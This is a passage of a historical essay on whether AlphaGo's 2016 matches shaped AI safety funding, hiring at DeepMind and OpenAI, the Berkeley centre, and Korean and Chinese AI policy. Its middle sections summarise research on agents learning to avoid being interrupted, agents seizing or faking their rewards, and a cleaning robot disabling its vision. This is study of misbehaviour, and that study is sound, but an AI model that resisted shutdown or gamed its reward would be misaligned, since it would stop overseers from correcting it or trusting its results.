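In the longer account, Karnofsky wrote that the "most dramatic update" came from the reception of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was much like MIRI's. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got much favourable attention, and Russell publicly agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving a machine goals that match what people want. Karnofsky was unimpressed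 by the critics' arguments, none of which used his own distinction between tools and agents.

The Puerto Rico conference was the next major step. Reports from it convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He also named some lesser influences. He had learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, which persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that their inner workings would be hard to inspect. MIRI had become better run, and he had come to think more highly of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good.

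He wrote that by early 2015 he believed the risk was real, and that the remaining question was whether the cause was still neglected now that Musk and others had taken it up. He then described the grant to the Future of Life Institute and Dewey's contract, both in 2015, and added that "over that period" he had also significantly changed his mind about how soon to expect transformative AI. He did not mention AlphaGo in this account.

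Karnofsky recalled changing his mind about timing in 2015, but the reports published at the time fit a later date equally well. The staff were still very uncertain about timing in August 2015, and Karnofsky had a definite estimate in May 2016. Both AlphaGo matches were played between those dates. If he did change his mind in 2015, the public news of the matches came too late to be the reason, and only a leak could have reached him in time. A leak is possible, because Olah and Amodei had been at the dinner in the summer of 2015 where Sutskever discussed what became OpenAI, but no one is known to have told them or Karnofsky about the Fan Hui match.

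His memory could be off by a few months. He was writing less than a year after the end of 2015, which makes an error less likely, but "that period" is vague, and Dewey's survey of the field continued into 2016. In May 2016 he said he had investigated the timing question "over the last year". He could have formed his view gradually between the spring of 2015 and the spring of 2016, which would fit everything he wrote, and AlphaGo could have contributed towards the end of that process.

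His silence about AlphaGo suggests that the match did not matter much to him, since in general he would quite likely have mentioned it if it had. He was writing six months after the games in Seoul, the most famous event in AI that year, for readers who would have recognised them at once, and he included influences as small as his housemates' opinions.

But most of the account concerns whether experts had good reasons to dismiss the risk. A Go match is irrelevant to that question, so he had no reason to mention one. He wrote only a sentence on timing and referred readers to the May posts, which did mention AlphaGo, for the case itself. The omission is therefore good evidence that the match did not persuade him that AI was dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it did not affect his forecast. His remark that "general excitement" about deep learning had risen may also have referred partly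 to AlphaGo.

He might also have played the match down on purpose, though the May posts give some reason to doubt it. In the second post he worried that exaggerated press coverage of AI risk would lead to premature regulation, and he described the posts as part of a communications strategy. That worry would have given him a reason not to say that the match had frightened him. But in the same posts he gave a 10 percent chance of something on the scale of the industrial revolution within twenty years, and leaving out a Go match would have done little to make that sound moderate.

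### Effects on existence, timing and size

The match with Fan Hui did not lead Open Philanthropy to take up AI risk. In June 2014 Karnofsky hoped to make it a priority, and by the time of the match his organisation had spent over a million dollars on it and had a specialist working on a trial basis. Coefficient Giving's later *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* dates the launch of its AI grantmaking to around 2015 and 2016, a range too broad to show that the work began before the match.

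The AlphaGo matches are also unlikely to have affected the timing. The staff had planned to decide about a full-time specialist by mid-March 2016, and they seem to have kept roughly to that schedule. If anything, the 29 April review came late.

The amount of senior staff time is the one thing that AlphaGo may well have changed. Karnofsky said that his forecast determined how highly he ranked the cause, and he listed AlphaGo among the evidence for the forecast. His account therefore connects AlphaGo to the ranking, but each step in the connection is weak. Go was one of four examples, and a qualified one. The examples supported one part of an argument that rested mainly on the advisers' estimates, and Karnofsky recalled reaching his conclusion before the news was public. Without AlphaGo, he might have ranked the cause slightly lower, but he is very unlikely to have ranked it much lower.

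Internal emails from January to March 2016 could change this assessment, particularly if they showed when Karnofsky decided to work on the cause himself and what he had been reading that week. The published posts are a fuller record than that of any other institution in this history, but the people who made the decision also chose what to publish.

### The Berkeley grant

The Center for Human-Compatible AI began with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. *UC Berkeley* (2016), the centre's notice of 29 August, consists of one sentence about the grant and a pointer to the funder's website. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, was to lead the centre, with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan.

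Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy, he had three other sources of money for his own research and his students':

| Source | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Leverhulme Trust, over ten years | $1,500,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $340,000 |
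| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a research funder in the US military | $280,000 |

He had already committed most of this or soon would, and he did not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic science, for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. But final proposals were not due until January 2017, a decision would take some months more, and competition was fierce. Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely funder in the near future.

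According to the grant page, the staff had discussed supporting Russell's work with him several times, but they began to discuss a new centre "in more concrete terms" only after deciding to make AI a major priority for 2016. Their reasons for the grant were that a well-funded centre at a major university would help establish AI safety as an academic field, and that Russell seemed more focused on the risks than any comparably senior academic they knew of. They didn't cite recent progress in AI, including in Go, as a reason.

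### Why the two cases count as one

The Berkeley centre therefore depended on Open Philanthropy's decision. The match may have influenced the centre if it influenced that decision. Otherwise, the centre is not evidence of AlphaGo's influence unless the match influenced Russell in some other way.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Open Philanthropy would not have made AI a major priority in 2016 without AlphaGo, and a 50 percent chance that Russell would have had no centre if it had not. The chance that the centre owed its existence to AlphaGo by this route is then 10 percent. It cannot exceed 20 percent, because AlphaGo could affect the centre this way only by affecting Open Philanthropy's priorities. Someone who treated the two announcements as separate responses to the games in Seoul would count the same 20 percent twice.

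The even chance is a guess, but there are reasons not to put it much higher. Open Philanthropy had talked to Russell about a grant before 2016 and had said since March 2015 that AI risk was worth investing in. If AI risk had been only an ordinary focus area, Open Philanthropy would still have been looking for people to fund, and Russell was the most obvious academic. He might then have received a smaller grant, or waited for National Science Foundation funding and opened his centre in 2017 or later.

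Russell had also helped change Karnofsky's mind. He gave GiveWell an interview at the start of its investigation, he agreed with the central argument of *Superintelligence* when most of his colleagues had not engaged with it, and the staff relied on his replies to the book's critics in their August 2015 report. By 2016 Open Philanthropy was funding Russell, whose views had helped persuade it to fund the field. Each had been influencing the other since early 2014, so an event in 2016 is less needed to explain the funding.

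### When Russell became concerned

Russell was evidently concerned about the long-term effects of AI about seventeen years before AlphaGo's first match, so AlphaGo was not what made him want a centre. In GiveWell's notes of that first interview, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he recalled running a workshop in the late 1990s called "The Big Picture". It left him with the impression that most people in AI were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances.

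Russell seems to have become preoccupied with the question "What if we succeed?" around 2013, judging by Henshall's *Stuart Russell*, a 2023 profile in *Time*. In 2013 an email from Human Rights Watch also led him to campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. By February 2014 he was on the advisory board of CSER in Cambridge. He told GiveWell that the case for putting off work on AI risks was weaker than five or ten years before, because progress had accelerated in many parts of AI and companies stood to make billions from small improvements.

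In the same interview, Russell described the problem the centre would later study. He said it was hard to see how anyone could write down a goal for a machine without risking unacceptable decisions, and that teaching the machine by rewards did not avoid the problem, since somebody still has to define what earns a reward. He thought the field's main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework. He proposed taking about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two, spending a few years getting results, and then asking the large government funders for a full programme. He suggested that GiveWell talk to Bart Selman of Cornell, who became one of the centre's collaborators two and a half years later.

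His own approach to the problem also dates from 2014. Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty* describes him riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal one winter evening that year, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that people should build AI to support human experiences like that one. The story sounds like one he has told often, but it is consistent with what he did next. In 2015 he won a grant from the Future of Life Institute for work on machines that learn what people value, and in August 2016 he and his colleagues published a method that could let a robot learn a person's goals by observing that person.

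When the centre opened, Russell told the Future of Life Institute that he was thrilled to launch "a serious attack" on what Bostrom had called the essential task of our age (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). He mentioned the work the institute had already funded and the students he hoped to recruit, but not AlphaGo.

The games in Seoul may have made Russell more impatient, or made it easier for him to recruit colleagues and students that summer. But by February 2014 he already had the concern, the research problem and a plan for building up the field. He lacked the money for a centre, which Open Philanthropy supplied.

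## Staff and spending records: safety hires at DeepMind and OpenAI

Hires are harder to date than new research centres, which have an application, a grant and an opening day. Often the only public record of a hire is a tweet, a line on a personal page or a changed affiliation on a paper. These records show that the researcher had started work by a certain day, but the company and the researcher may have agreed on the hire months earlier.

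A hire also requires both a researcher who chooses to work on safety and a company that chooses to pay for it. Someone who had worried about AI since 2011 did not need AlphaGo to become interested, but a company might not have created the job without it. The evidence is much better for the researchers' choices than for the companies'.

### Laurent Orseau and the paper on interruptible agents

The earliest safety researcher documented at DeepMind is Laurent Orseau, a French computer scientist. He was an associate professor at AgroParisTech in Paris when MIRI interviewed him for *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). In 2011 he and Mark Ring had shown that some kinds of advanced agent would maximise their rewards by taking control of their own inputs. He explained that an agent can easily fake a reward but can't fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would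 plant for itself to find.

Orseau had moved to Google by 11 January 2015, when CSER listed him among the company's staff who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter. He joined well before AlphaGo's first game against Fan Hui. CSER gave his employer only as Google, so he may have started outside DeepMind. Google may also have hired him for something other than safety. In 2013 he said his goal was a practical theory of artificial general intelligence, which would have interested DeepMind apart from any concern with safety.

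Orseau's first documented safety work at DeepMind is *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. It examines how people can stop a machine that learns by trial and error without teaching it to avoid being stopped. In the paper's example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

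Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour and having the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, can already do this if the interruptions leave it enough chances to explore. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, even if the robot takes a different one. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually takes, so it needs a small modification.

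"Safely Interruptible Agents" must have had its main results before Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo. The paper became public on 1 June 2016, the date of MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). That was eleven weeks after Lee's last game, so the date alone could make the paper look like a response to the match. But it had been submitted to the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), whose *Submission Instructions* give a deadline of 1 March, eight days before the first game in Seoul. UAI allowed revisions to the text until 23 May.

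The Fan Hui match is harder to rule out. The public had known about it for only 34 days when submissions closed, which is little time to define a new concept and prove theorems about it. But Orseau worked at DeepMind and could have known since October, almost five months before the deadline. Still, the paper continued older work. Armstrong had suggested in 2015 that designers could compensate an agent for the reward it loses when interrupted, and his 2010 report *Utility indifference* covered a related idea. Since 2011, Orseau had been studying how agents subvert their rewards.

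DeepMind was therefore paying for some safety research by 1 March 2016, and its founders were happy to be associated with it. Hassabis and Legg both pinned tweets about the paper to their profiles, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*.

### The hires of November 2016

The first dated mention of a safety team at DeepMind is from 25 November 2016, 255 days after the last game in Seoul. Business Insider reported that day that the company had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its "AI safety group", and quoted a tweet in which Krakovna said she had just joined. The reporter could not establish when DeepMind had formed the group, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

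The group existed before the article. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike was asked about his application and recalled that the technical safety team "was very small, so they were just building it up". Orseau may have made up most of the team at that point.

DeepMind's announcements are little help in dating the team. The company's founders, Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017), reviewed the previous year in *DeepMind's work in 2016*, posted on its website on 3 January 2017. They covered AlphaGo, speech synthesis and the cooling of Google's data centres, but mentioned safety only as one of the topics for the Partnership on AI, an industry body DeepMind had helped to found. They left out the safety team, which had already existed for more than five weeks. The company's silence in 2015 is therefore poor evidence that it had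 no safety staff that year.

Krakovna was interested in safety long before the matches. In *Victoria Krakovna*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which she co-founded, she wrote that she became convinced of safety's importance in graduate school and that this led to the institute's founding. She must therefore have held that view by the spring of 2014, when the institute was founded. She joined DeepMind after finishing her doctorate at Harvard, which explains the timing of her move at least as well as AlphaGo does.

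After a doctorate at the Australian National University, Leike spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute, which hired him for its Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, the Oxford and Cambridge centre funded by the 2015 grants programme. While there, he worked with OpenAI and DeepMind on what a learning program should do when its reward signal becomes sparse or disappears, and with Orseau on how learning programs react when their goals change. The institute and DeepMind met weekly to discuss technical safety in 2016, so DeepMind knew his work before it hired him.

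Leike's 2016 Oxford post is the earliest dated evidence of his interest in safety, although an older paper or workshop list could easily push the date back. He told Wiblin and Harris that he left Oxford because he had come to think experiments were more valuable than theory in this area. He said he changed his mind because few people were doing such experiments and he found them easier to approach. Watching AlphaGo might lead someone to the same view, but he mentioned it only as a project that DeepMind had mostly finished before he arrived.

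Business Insider described Ortega as a Cambridge PhD who applied information theory and statistical mechanics to sequences of decisions. This description doesn't show whether he was interested in safety before DeepMind approached him.

### Amodei, Christiano and the first safety work at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had included safety in their plan of June 2015, so what needs dating is when they began to pay people for it.

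Two of the people they eventually hired, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had been involved with the subject for years. On 27 October 2013 Amodei joined Karnofsky and Steinhardt in questioning MIRI's staff about their plans. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because it used perceptual systems whose inner workings nobody could follow, and he asked at what level of a design the system's overall goals began to matter. His interest in safety predates the Fan Hui match by almost two years, but he was then far from agreeing with MIRI about what to do. AlphaGo could have influenced his later views.

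At the same meeting, MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser said that "Paul" was developing an idea called probabilistic metamathematics, which came from a November 2012 workshop. MIRI also lists a talk by Christiano with that title. He was therefore working on problems that MIRI considered relevant to safety nearly three years before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

In June 2016 both men were among the six authors of a paper that set out research problems for the field. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They illustrated five ways to prevent accidents with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

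- Avoiding side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it should not disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should handle a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, without having to ask somebody every time.
- Safe exploration: it can experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
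- Robustness to distributional shift: what it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The paper's affiliations give an approximate date for each move to OpenAI. Amodei is listed under Google Brain, so he had not yet joined OpenAI when the team prepared the paper. Only John Schulman is listed under OpenAI. Christiano is listed under Berkeley, but the acknowledgements say that a 2015 Future of Life Institute grant supported him and that he did a minority of his work as a contractor, partly at OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore paying him for safety research by June 2016, within about six months of its launch.

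By 2017 both men were at OpenAI. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) welcomed a collaboration between OpenAI's and DeepMind's "safety teams" on programs that learn from human feedback. Amodei, Christiano and Leike all worked on it. In *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Bergal (2019) still described Christiano as a member of OpenAI's safety team.

*Concrete Problems* is less useful than the interruptibility paper for dating the start of the work, because it had no conference deadline to show how long before June the results were ready. Its introduction mentions Go once, in a list of areas of rapid progress that also includes computer vision, video games and autonomous vehicles. The paper argues that accidents were becoming more important because reinforcement learning was increasingly promising, agents and their surroundings were growing more complex,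 and people were giving AI systems more autonomy. AlphaGo was a good example of the first trend, as DeepMind's Atari player had been a year earlier. But two members of the team had already written informal posts about safety, one of which dates from June 2015, and the paper credits those posts with inspiring parts of it.

Amodei and colleagues also thanked Orseau, Legg, Sutskever and Krakovna for detailed feedback. So Krakovna and people at both companies were commenting on this research about five months before DeepMind hired her.

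| Person | Joined | Previous employer or university | Earliest evidence of interest in safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurent Orseau | Google between September 2013 and January 2015; at DeepMind by June 2016 | AgroParisTech | Paper of 2011 on agents that seize their rewards | MIRI, CSER |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | DeepMind, about November 2016 | Harvard, as a doctoral student | Co-founding of the Future of Life Institute, 2014 | Business Insider, Future of Life Institute |
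| Jan Leike | DeepMind, by 25 November 2016 | Future of Humanity Institute | Post at the Oxford institute, 2016 | Wiblin and Harris, Future of Humanity Institute |
| Pedro Ortega | DeepMind, by 25 November 2016 | Unknown | None before he joined | Business Insider |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, as a contractor by June 2016 | Berkeley | Work on an idea from MIRI's workshop of November 2012 | Amodei and colleagues, Open Philanthropy |
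| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, between June 2016 and 2017 | Google Brain | Debate with MIRI, October 2013 | Amodei and colleagues, Open Philanthropy |

Four of the six safety hires are known to have been interested in AI safety before January 2016, but only Orseau is known to have worked for DeepMind or OpenAI by then. Amodei and Christiano both attended OpenAI's founding dinner, so Altman and Brockman could have offered them jobs when the first formal offers went out in 2015, but there is no evidence that they did.

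### Spending and headcount from 2014 to 2017

If AlphaGo had set off a wave of hiring, the whole field might have started growing faster in 2016. The best figures come from a review Seb Farquhar wrote for the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. The review also appeared as AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar counted organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and left out ordinary computer science that might prove useful. He tried to count money in the year people spent it, not the year a funder promised it.

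| Year | Estimated spending | Increase on the year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $1.53 million | 87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $3.28 million | 100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | $3.94 million | 60% |

Spending rose by more than twice as many dollars in 2016, the year of the Lee Sedol match, as in 2015, but the percentage growth was only slightly faster. If spending had grown by 87 percent again, it would have reached about $6.15 million in 2016, $410,000 less than Farquhar estimated. He assumed that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, which he called a very loose approximation. At that rate, an error of less than one and a half researcher-years would account for the difference.

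Most of the increase came from money pledged in 2015. Farquhar assumed that recipients of the Future of Life Institute's grants spent nothing in 2015 and 37 percent of their money in 2016, because universities take months to process a grant. The grants came to about $7 million, so recipients would have spent about $2.6 million in 2016, or 79 percent of that year's increase. Without the strategic research centre, which may have spent its $1.5 million on a different schedule, the figure is about $2 million, or 62 percent. The institute had awarded all the grants before the Fan Hui match.

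The apparent growth in spending also depends heavily on how quickly the winners are assumed to have spent their money, which they had from September 2015. If they spent a tenth of it by the end of that year, and correspondingly less in 2016, spending would have grown by 127 percent in 2015 and 47 percent in 2016, so growth would appear to have slowed in the year of the match.

The main problem is that three yearly totals give only two growth rates, which better estimates would not change. Only the second growth rate covers a period when the public knew about AlphaGo. That year also included most of the first spending from the grants and OpenAI's first full year of work, and a single growth rate can't show how much each contributed. A total for all of 2016 also can't show whether spending changed after 27 January or after 15 March. Monthly figures would help, but the grant money was arriving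 in the same months as the news from Seoul.

The 2017 figure adds little because it is a forecast, which Farquhar made in February of that year using data he called "a very loose guess". It also includes the first substantial spending by the centres at Cambridge and Berkeley, whose funding decisions have separate histories, and an assumed $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills.

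MIRI, the largest technical group, doubled its research team from three to six in 2015, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017). New researchers arrived in March, August, September and December. MIRI then slowed its growth to integrate them, and AI Impacts puts the team at seven at the end of 2016. By then DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had arrived right at the end of the year. OpenAI and Google Brain probably each had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5.

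Some of the growth in industry came from people already in the field. Farquhar noted that several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Under his method, a researcher who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much as before. When Leike left Oxford for DeepMind in London, estimated spending rose without adding a researcher to the field. If AlphaGo caused DeepMind to hire him, the spending figures would overstate AlphaGo's effect on safety research.

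The arrival of new funders may be a better test of AlphaGo's influence on money. Dewey had thought it quite possible that growing attention to artificial general intelligence would bring many new funders into the field, but not many had come by the time of his 2017 talk. AlphaGo drew much of that attention, so the match does not seem to have brought in many new donors, though it could still have influenced companies that were already spending.

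### Why AlphaGo's influence on hiring is hard to rule out

The Leverhulme competition took almost a year, but a company can decide to hire a researcher and have them start within a few months. DeepMind could therefore have decided on its November hires entirely after the games in Seoul. At OpenAI, Amodei also joined after both matches, while Christiano's contract began sometime between December 2015 and June 2016.

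All three of DeepMind's founders interviewed Leike, and by the time he joined, they had known the result of the Fan Hui match from inside the company for about a year. The order and channel conditions therefore give almost no reason to rule out an effect on DeepMind's later hires. The only remaining question is whether the company would have acted differently without AlphaGo, and its founders, unlike Karnofsky, never published their reasoning.

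DeepMind's founders had reasons to hire safety researchers apart from AlphaGo. They had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference and signed the letter in January 2015, and they already employed Orseau. The supply of candidates was also growing for reasons unrelated to Go. Musk's gift had paid for the centre that hired Leike, and Krakovna's own institute distributed the money. AlphaGo is therefore unlikely to have determined whether DeepMind did safety research, but it quite possibly affected the timing or size of that work, since the team went from perhaps one person to three or four in the year after Lee lost. If the founders had concluded from AlphaGo that their methods were advancing faster than they expected, a larger safety team would have been a sensible response.

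AlphaGo could also have influenced where safety researchers wanted to work. Krakovna wrote that DeepMind was a great place for safety research because watching AI's abilities develop helps researchers make progress on safety. For that reason, someone who already cared about safety might have found DeepMind more attractive after March 2016, in which case the match would have affected her choice of employer but not of field.

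The case for an effect at OpenAI is weaker, because its founders had planned for safety work from the start. A year after its launch, OpenAI had the equivalent of only about one full-time employee working on safety, so if AlphaGo had made the founders more anxious about accidents, that had not yet led to many safety hires.

The most useful missing record is the date when DeepMind approved the three posts that Krakovna, Leike and Ortega filled. If the founders approved them before October 2015 and then took a year to find suitable people, AlphaGo had little influence on the hires. If they approved them in April 2016, the match is a plausible reason for the hires, along with the favourable reception of Orseau's paper and the arrival of researchers whose training others had paid for.

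## Recollections and comparison cases: where AlphaGo is credited with a decision

South Korea's government, unlike DeepMind's founders, explained its decision within days of the games in Seoul, when it promised a large sum for AI research. Many writers also credit AlphaGo with prompting China's 2017 national AI plan. Both governments wanted to build AI, so neither programme is an AI risk institution. But they show what kind of evidence to expect when AlphaGo did affect a decision, which helps in judging how much a lack of such evidence means in other cases.

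### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, the South Korean government said it would spend 1 trillion won (then about $840 million) on AI by 2020. HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* reported that Samsung Electronics, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, Naver, SK Telecom and KT had agreed to join a new private research institute. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported that the science ministry had promised to fund the institute's core research projects once the companies had set it up.

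South Korean officials openly gave the match as a reason for the country's AI strategy. McFaul, Chahal and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, report that President Park Geun-hye was grateful for the "AlphaGo shock", as she called it, because South Koreans had learned how much AI mattered before it was too late. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the strategy as a response to "soaring public attention".

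The case easily meets the order and channel conditions, since the country was watching. It is harder to tell whether the government would have acted differently without the match, because much of the plan already existed.

On 14 March, the day before the last game, China News Service relayed Korean reports that the science ministry had set up a five-person AI unit because of the impact of AlphaGo's three straight wins. But the unit had formally started work the week before, and the third win came on Saturday 12 March. The ministry is unlikely to have found four civil servants and borrowed a fifth person from a research institute in the two days after the first game. The same report said that the government would publish a large plan for the AI industry the following month, including the research institute. An official said that AlphaGo's victory had made the government think a lot about AI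 policy.

The plan came out on 17 March instead of in April, so the match probably brought the announcement forward by two to six weeks. This fits ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, which reported on 15 March that the ministry had decided to "speed up its work" and that the institute was to open in the first half of the year. Six of the country's largest companies are also unlikely to have agreed to fund an institute in the two days after the match.

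Records from before the match show that the government was already paying for AI research. *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2016), which the journal accepted on 7 March, described the position just before the match. Exobrain, a ten-year project to build software that could answer questions at the level of an expert, had begun in 2013 with a planned budget of 107 billion won, a quarter of it from industry. A project on understanding images and video followed in 2014. Kim thought all this too small and scattered, and called for more long-term research and a coordinating office under the president. According to a Korean newspaper headline of 28 January, the day after DeepMind disclosed the Fan Hui match, the government was already putting 30 billion won into AI that year.

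#### How much of the money was new

The size of the increase depends on what counts as AI research. The Korea Times' *Korea faces long road in AI drive* (2016), published on the day of the first game, quoted the researcher Choi Kye-young's estimate that AI had received only 3 percent of the roughly 600 billion won invested in software over five years. By that estimate, a trillion won would be a very large increase.

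The best comparison comes from Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at the government institute that evaluates Korean science spending. In *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study from later in 2016, he projected the government's 2016 budget for AI and related fields to 2020.

| What is counted | Period | Billion won |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of software investment, from Choi's estimate | Five years before the match | About 18 |
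| Science ministry's AI budget, from Kim | 2015 | 38 |
| Government research on AI and related fields, from Lee Dong-wook | 2016 | 135 |
| The same, projected on existing plans | 2016 to 2020 | 744 |
| Sum announced on 17 March | To 2020 | 1,000 |

On these figures, the government would have spent 744 billion won without any new promise, leaving about 256 billion, roughly a quarter of the headline sum, that the match could have added. Lee Dong-wook's category is broad, including 47.6 billion won for brain science in 2016 and only 2.9 billion for machine learning, the field that had produced AlphaGo. He also reported that ministries and companies were competing for the money, in some cases by presenting existing projects as AI.

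The true effect could be larger, because in August 2016 the government made AI one of its national strategic projects and gave it 768 billion won. It is unclear how much of this overlapped with the trillion won. The projection could also be wrong, since a government can cut a research budget.

The institute opened in October 2016, according to a timeline by the Korean software policy institute SPRi. That was at least three months later than the ministry had planned in March. The match may have made companies more willing to join, but it did not make the institute open any sooner.

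South Korea is therefore a well-documented case of AlphaGo affecting a decision. The documents support an effect on the timing and size of the country's AI programme, but not the claim that South Korea would otherwise have had no programme. Millions of Koreans watched the match, which was played in their own country, yet it seems to have brought the announcement forward by only a few weeks and added perhaps a third to planned spending. This is a reason for caution about claims that the match created institutions elsewhere.

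A government also has more reason than a private funder to mention a famous match, because voters have heard of it. ETNews wrote on 16 March that the AlphaGo craze was changing government policy and business strategy, and the Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AlphaGo shock* called for a long-term national plan. A minister who announced AI funding that week without mentioning AlphaGo would have seemed odd. Sam Altman and Holden Karnofsky faced no such pressure, so their silence about AlphaGo is weaker evidence that it had no effect on their decisions than a Korean minister's silence would have been.

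### China's "Sputnik moment"

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with targets running to 2030, on 20 July 2017 (DigiChina, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, 2017). That May, AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world.

The claim that Go had prompted the plan appeared almost immediately. On 23 July, Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) credited the *New York Times* with the idea that the defeats had given China a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which alarmed the United States into spending heavily on science. By 3 August, *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017), on the website of the Washington think tank CNAS, had made the same comparison.

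Writers disagree about which AlphaGo match to credit. Axios and CNAS named both. The investor Kai-Fu Lee credited the Ke Jie match, as did the South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'*, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* credited the Lee Sedol match. The two matches were fourteen months apart, and the order condition applies very differently to each.

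The Ke Jie match came too late to have started Chinese planning for AI. SPRi's timeline lists a three-year government action plan for AI in May 2016, a year before the match. The State Council released its plan less than eight weeks after Ke's last game, which is very little time to draft a national programme from scratch, but enough to change its tone or hurry its release.

The Lee Sedol match is a better candidate, since it came two months before the three-year plan and sixteen months before the national one. But Chinese interest in AI predates that match too. At China's main annual political meetings in March 2015, Li Yanhong, the chairman of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed project called China Brain, which was to include driverless cars, data analysis and robots for military and civilian use. In a paper finished before the match, Kim reported that AI then became a priority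 area in the government's plan for 2016 to 2020.

AlphaGo could still have made the 2017 plan more ambitious. To show this, one would want the kinds of evidence that exist for South Korea: an official naming the match at the time, an earlier schedule to compare with the actual one, and a projection of what the government would have spent anyway. The Sputnik comparison, made by journalists, policy analysts and an investor, supplies none of these. Axios reported that Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, so the government evidently found the match embarrassing, but that doesn't show the match led it to fund research.

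Some of the people who repeated the story had a reason to promote it. The Council on Foreign Relations article called for an American surge of "focus and funding", and a story about an alarmed rival supports that call. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) drew on Chinese policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang, and found that the logic of international capital and that of the Chinese developmental state converged in the way people talked about AI. This doesn't refute the claim about Go, but it is a reason to treat the phrase "Sputnik moment" as part of a political argument and not as a record of how officials decided.

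### Yudkowsky and the forums in 2016

People who already worried about AI discussed the matches as they happened. Their comments are useful because nobody yet knew the outcome.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote the longest of these reactions after the second game in Seoul and posted it during the third, on 12 March. The Future of Life Institute republished it three days later. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, began by noting that AlphaGo is designed to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Professionals had judged the first two games to be close, or even to favour Lee, until late in play. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee had been losing steadily throughout and that no human could see it, because a program playing for a certain half-point win does not need a visible lead. He thought this accidentally gave a useful illustration of the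 danger that people opposing a more intelligent AI system may not notice they have lost until the end.

Yudkowsky drew two conclusions about the pace of progress. The first was that an AI system might go from interesting to overwhelming before anybody had time to respond, since AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee in five months. The second was that DeepMind had overtaken every other Go program largely by itself. Yudkowsky had argued in a long-running debate with the economist Robin Hanson that a single group with an important insight could leap far ahead, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across many firms trading components with one another. DeepMind had not needed to buy anything from the companies that sold Go programs, though Yudkowsky acknowledged that it had reused their best-known idea, Monte Carlo tree search.

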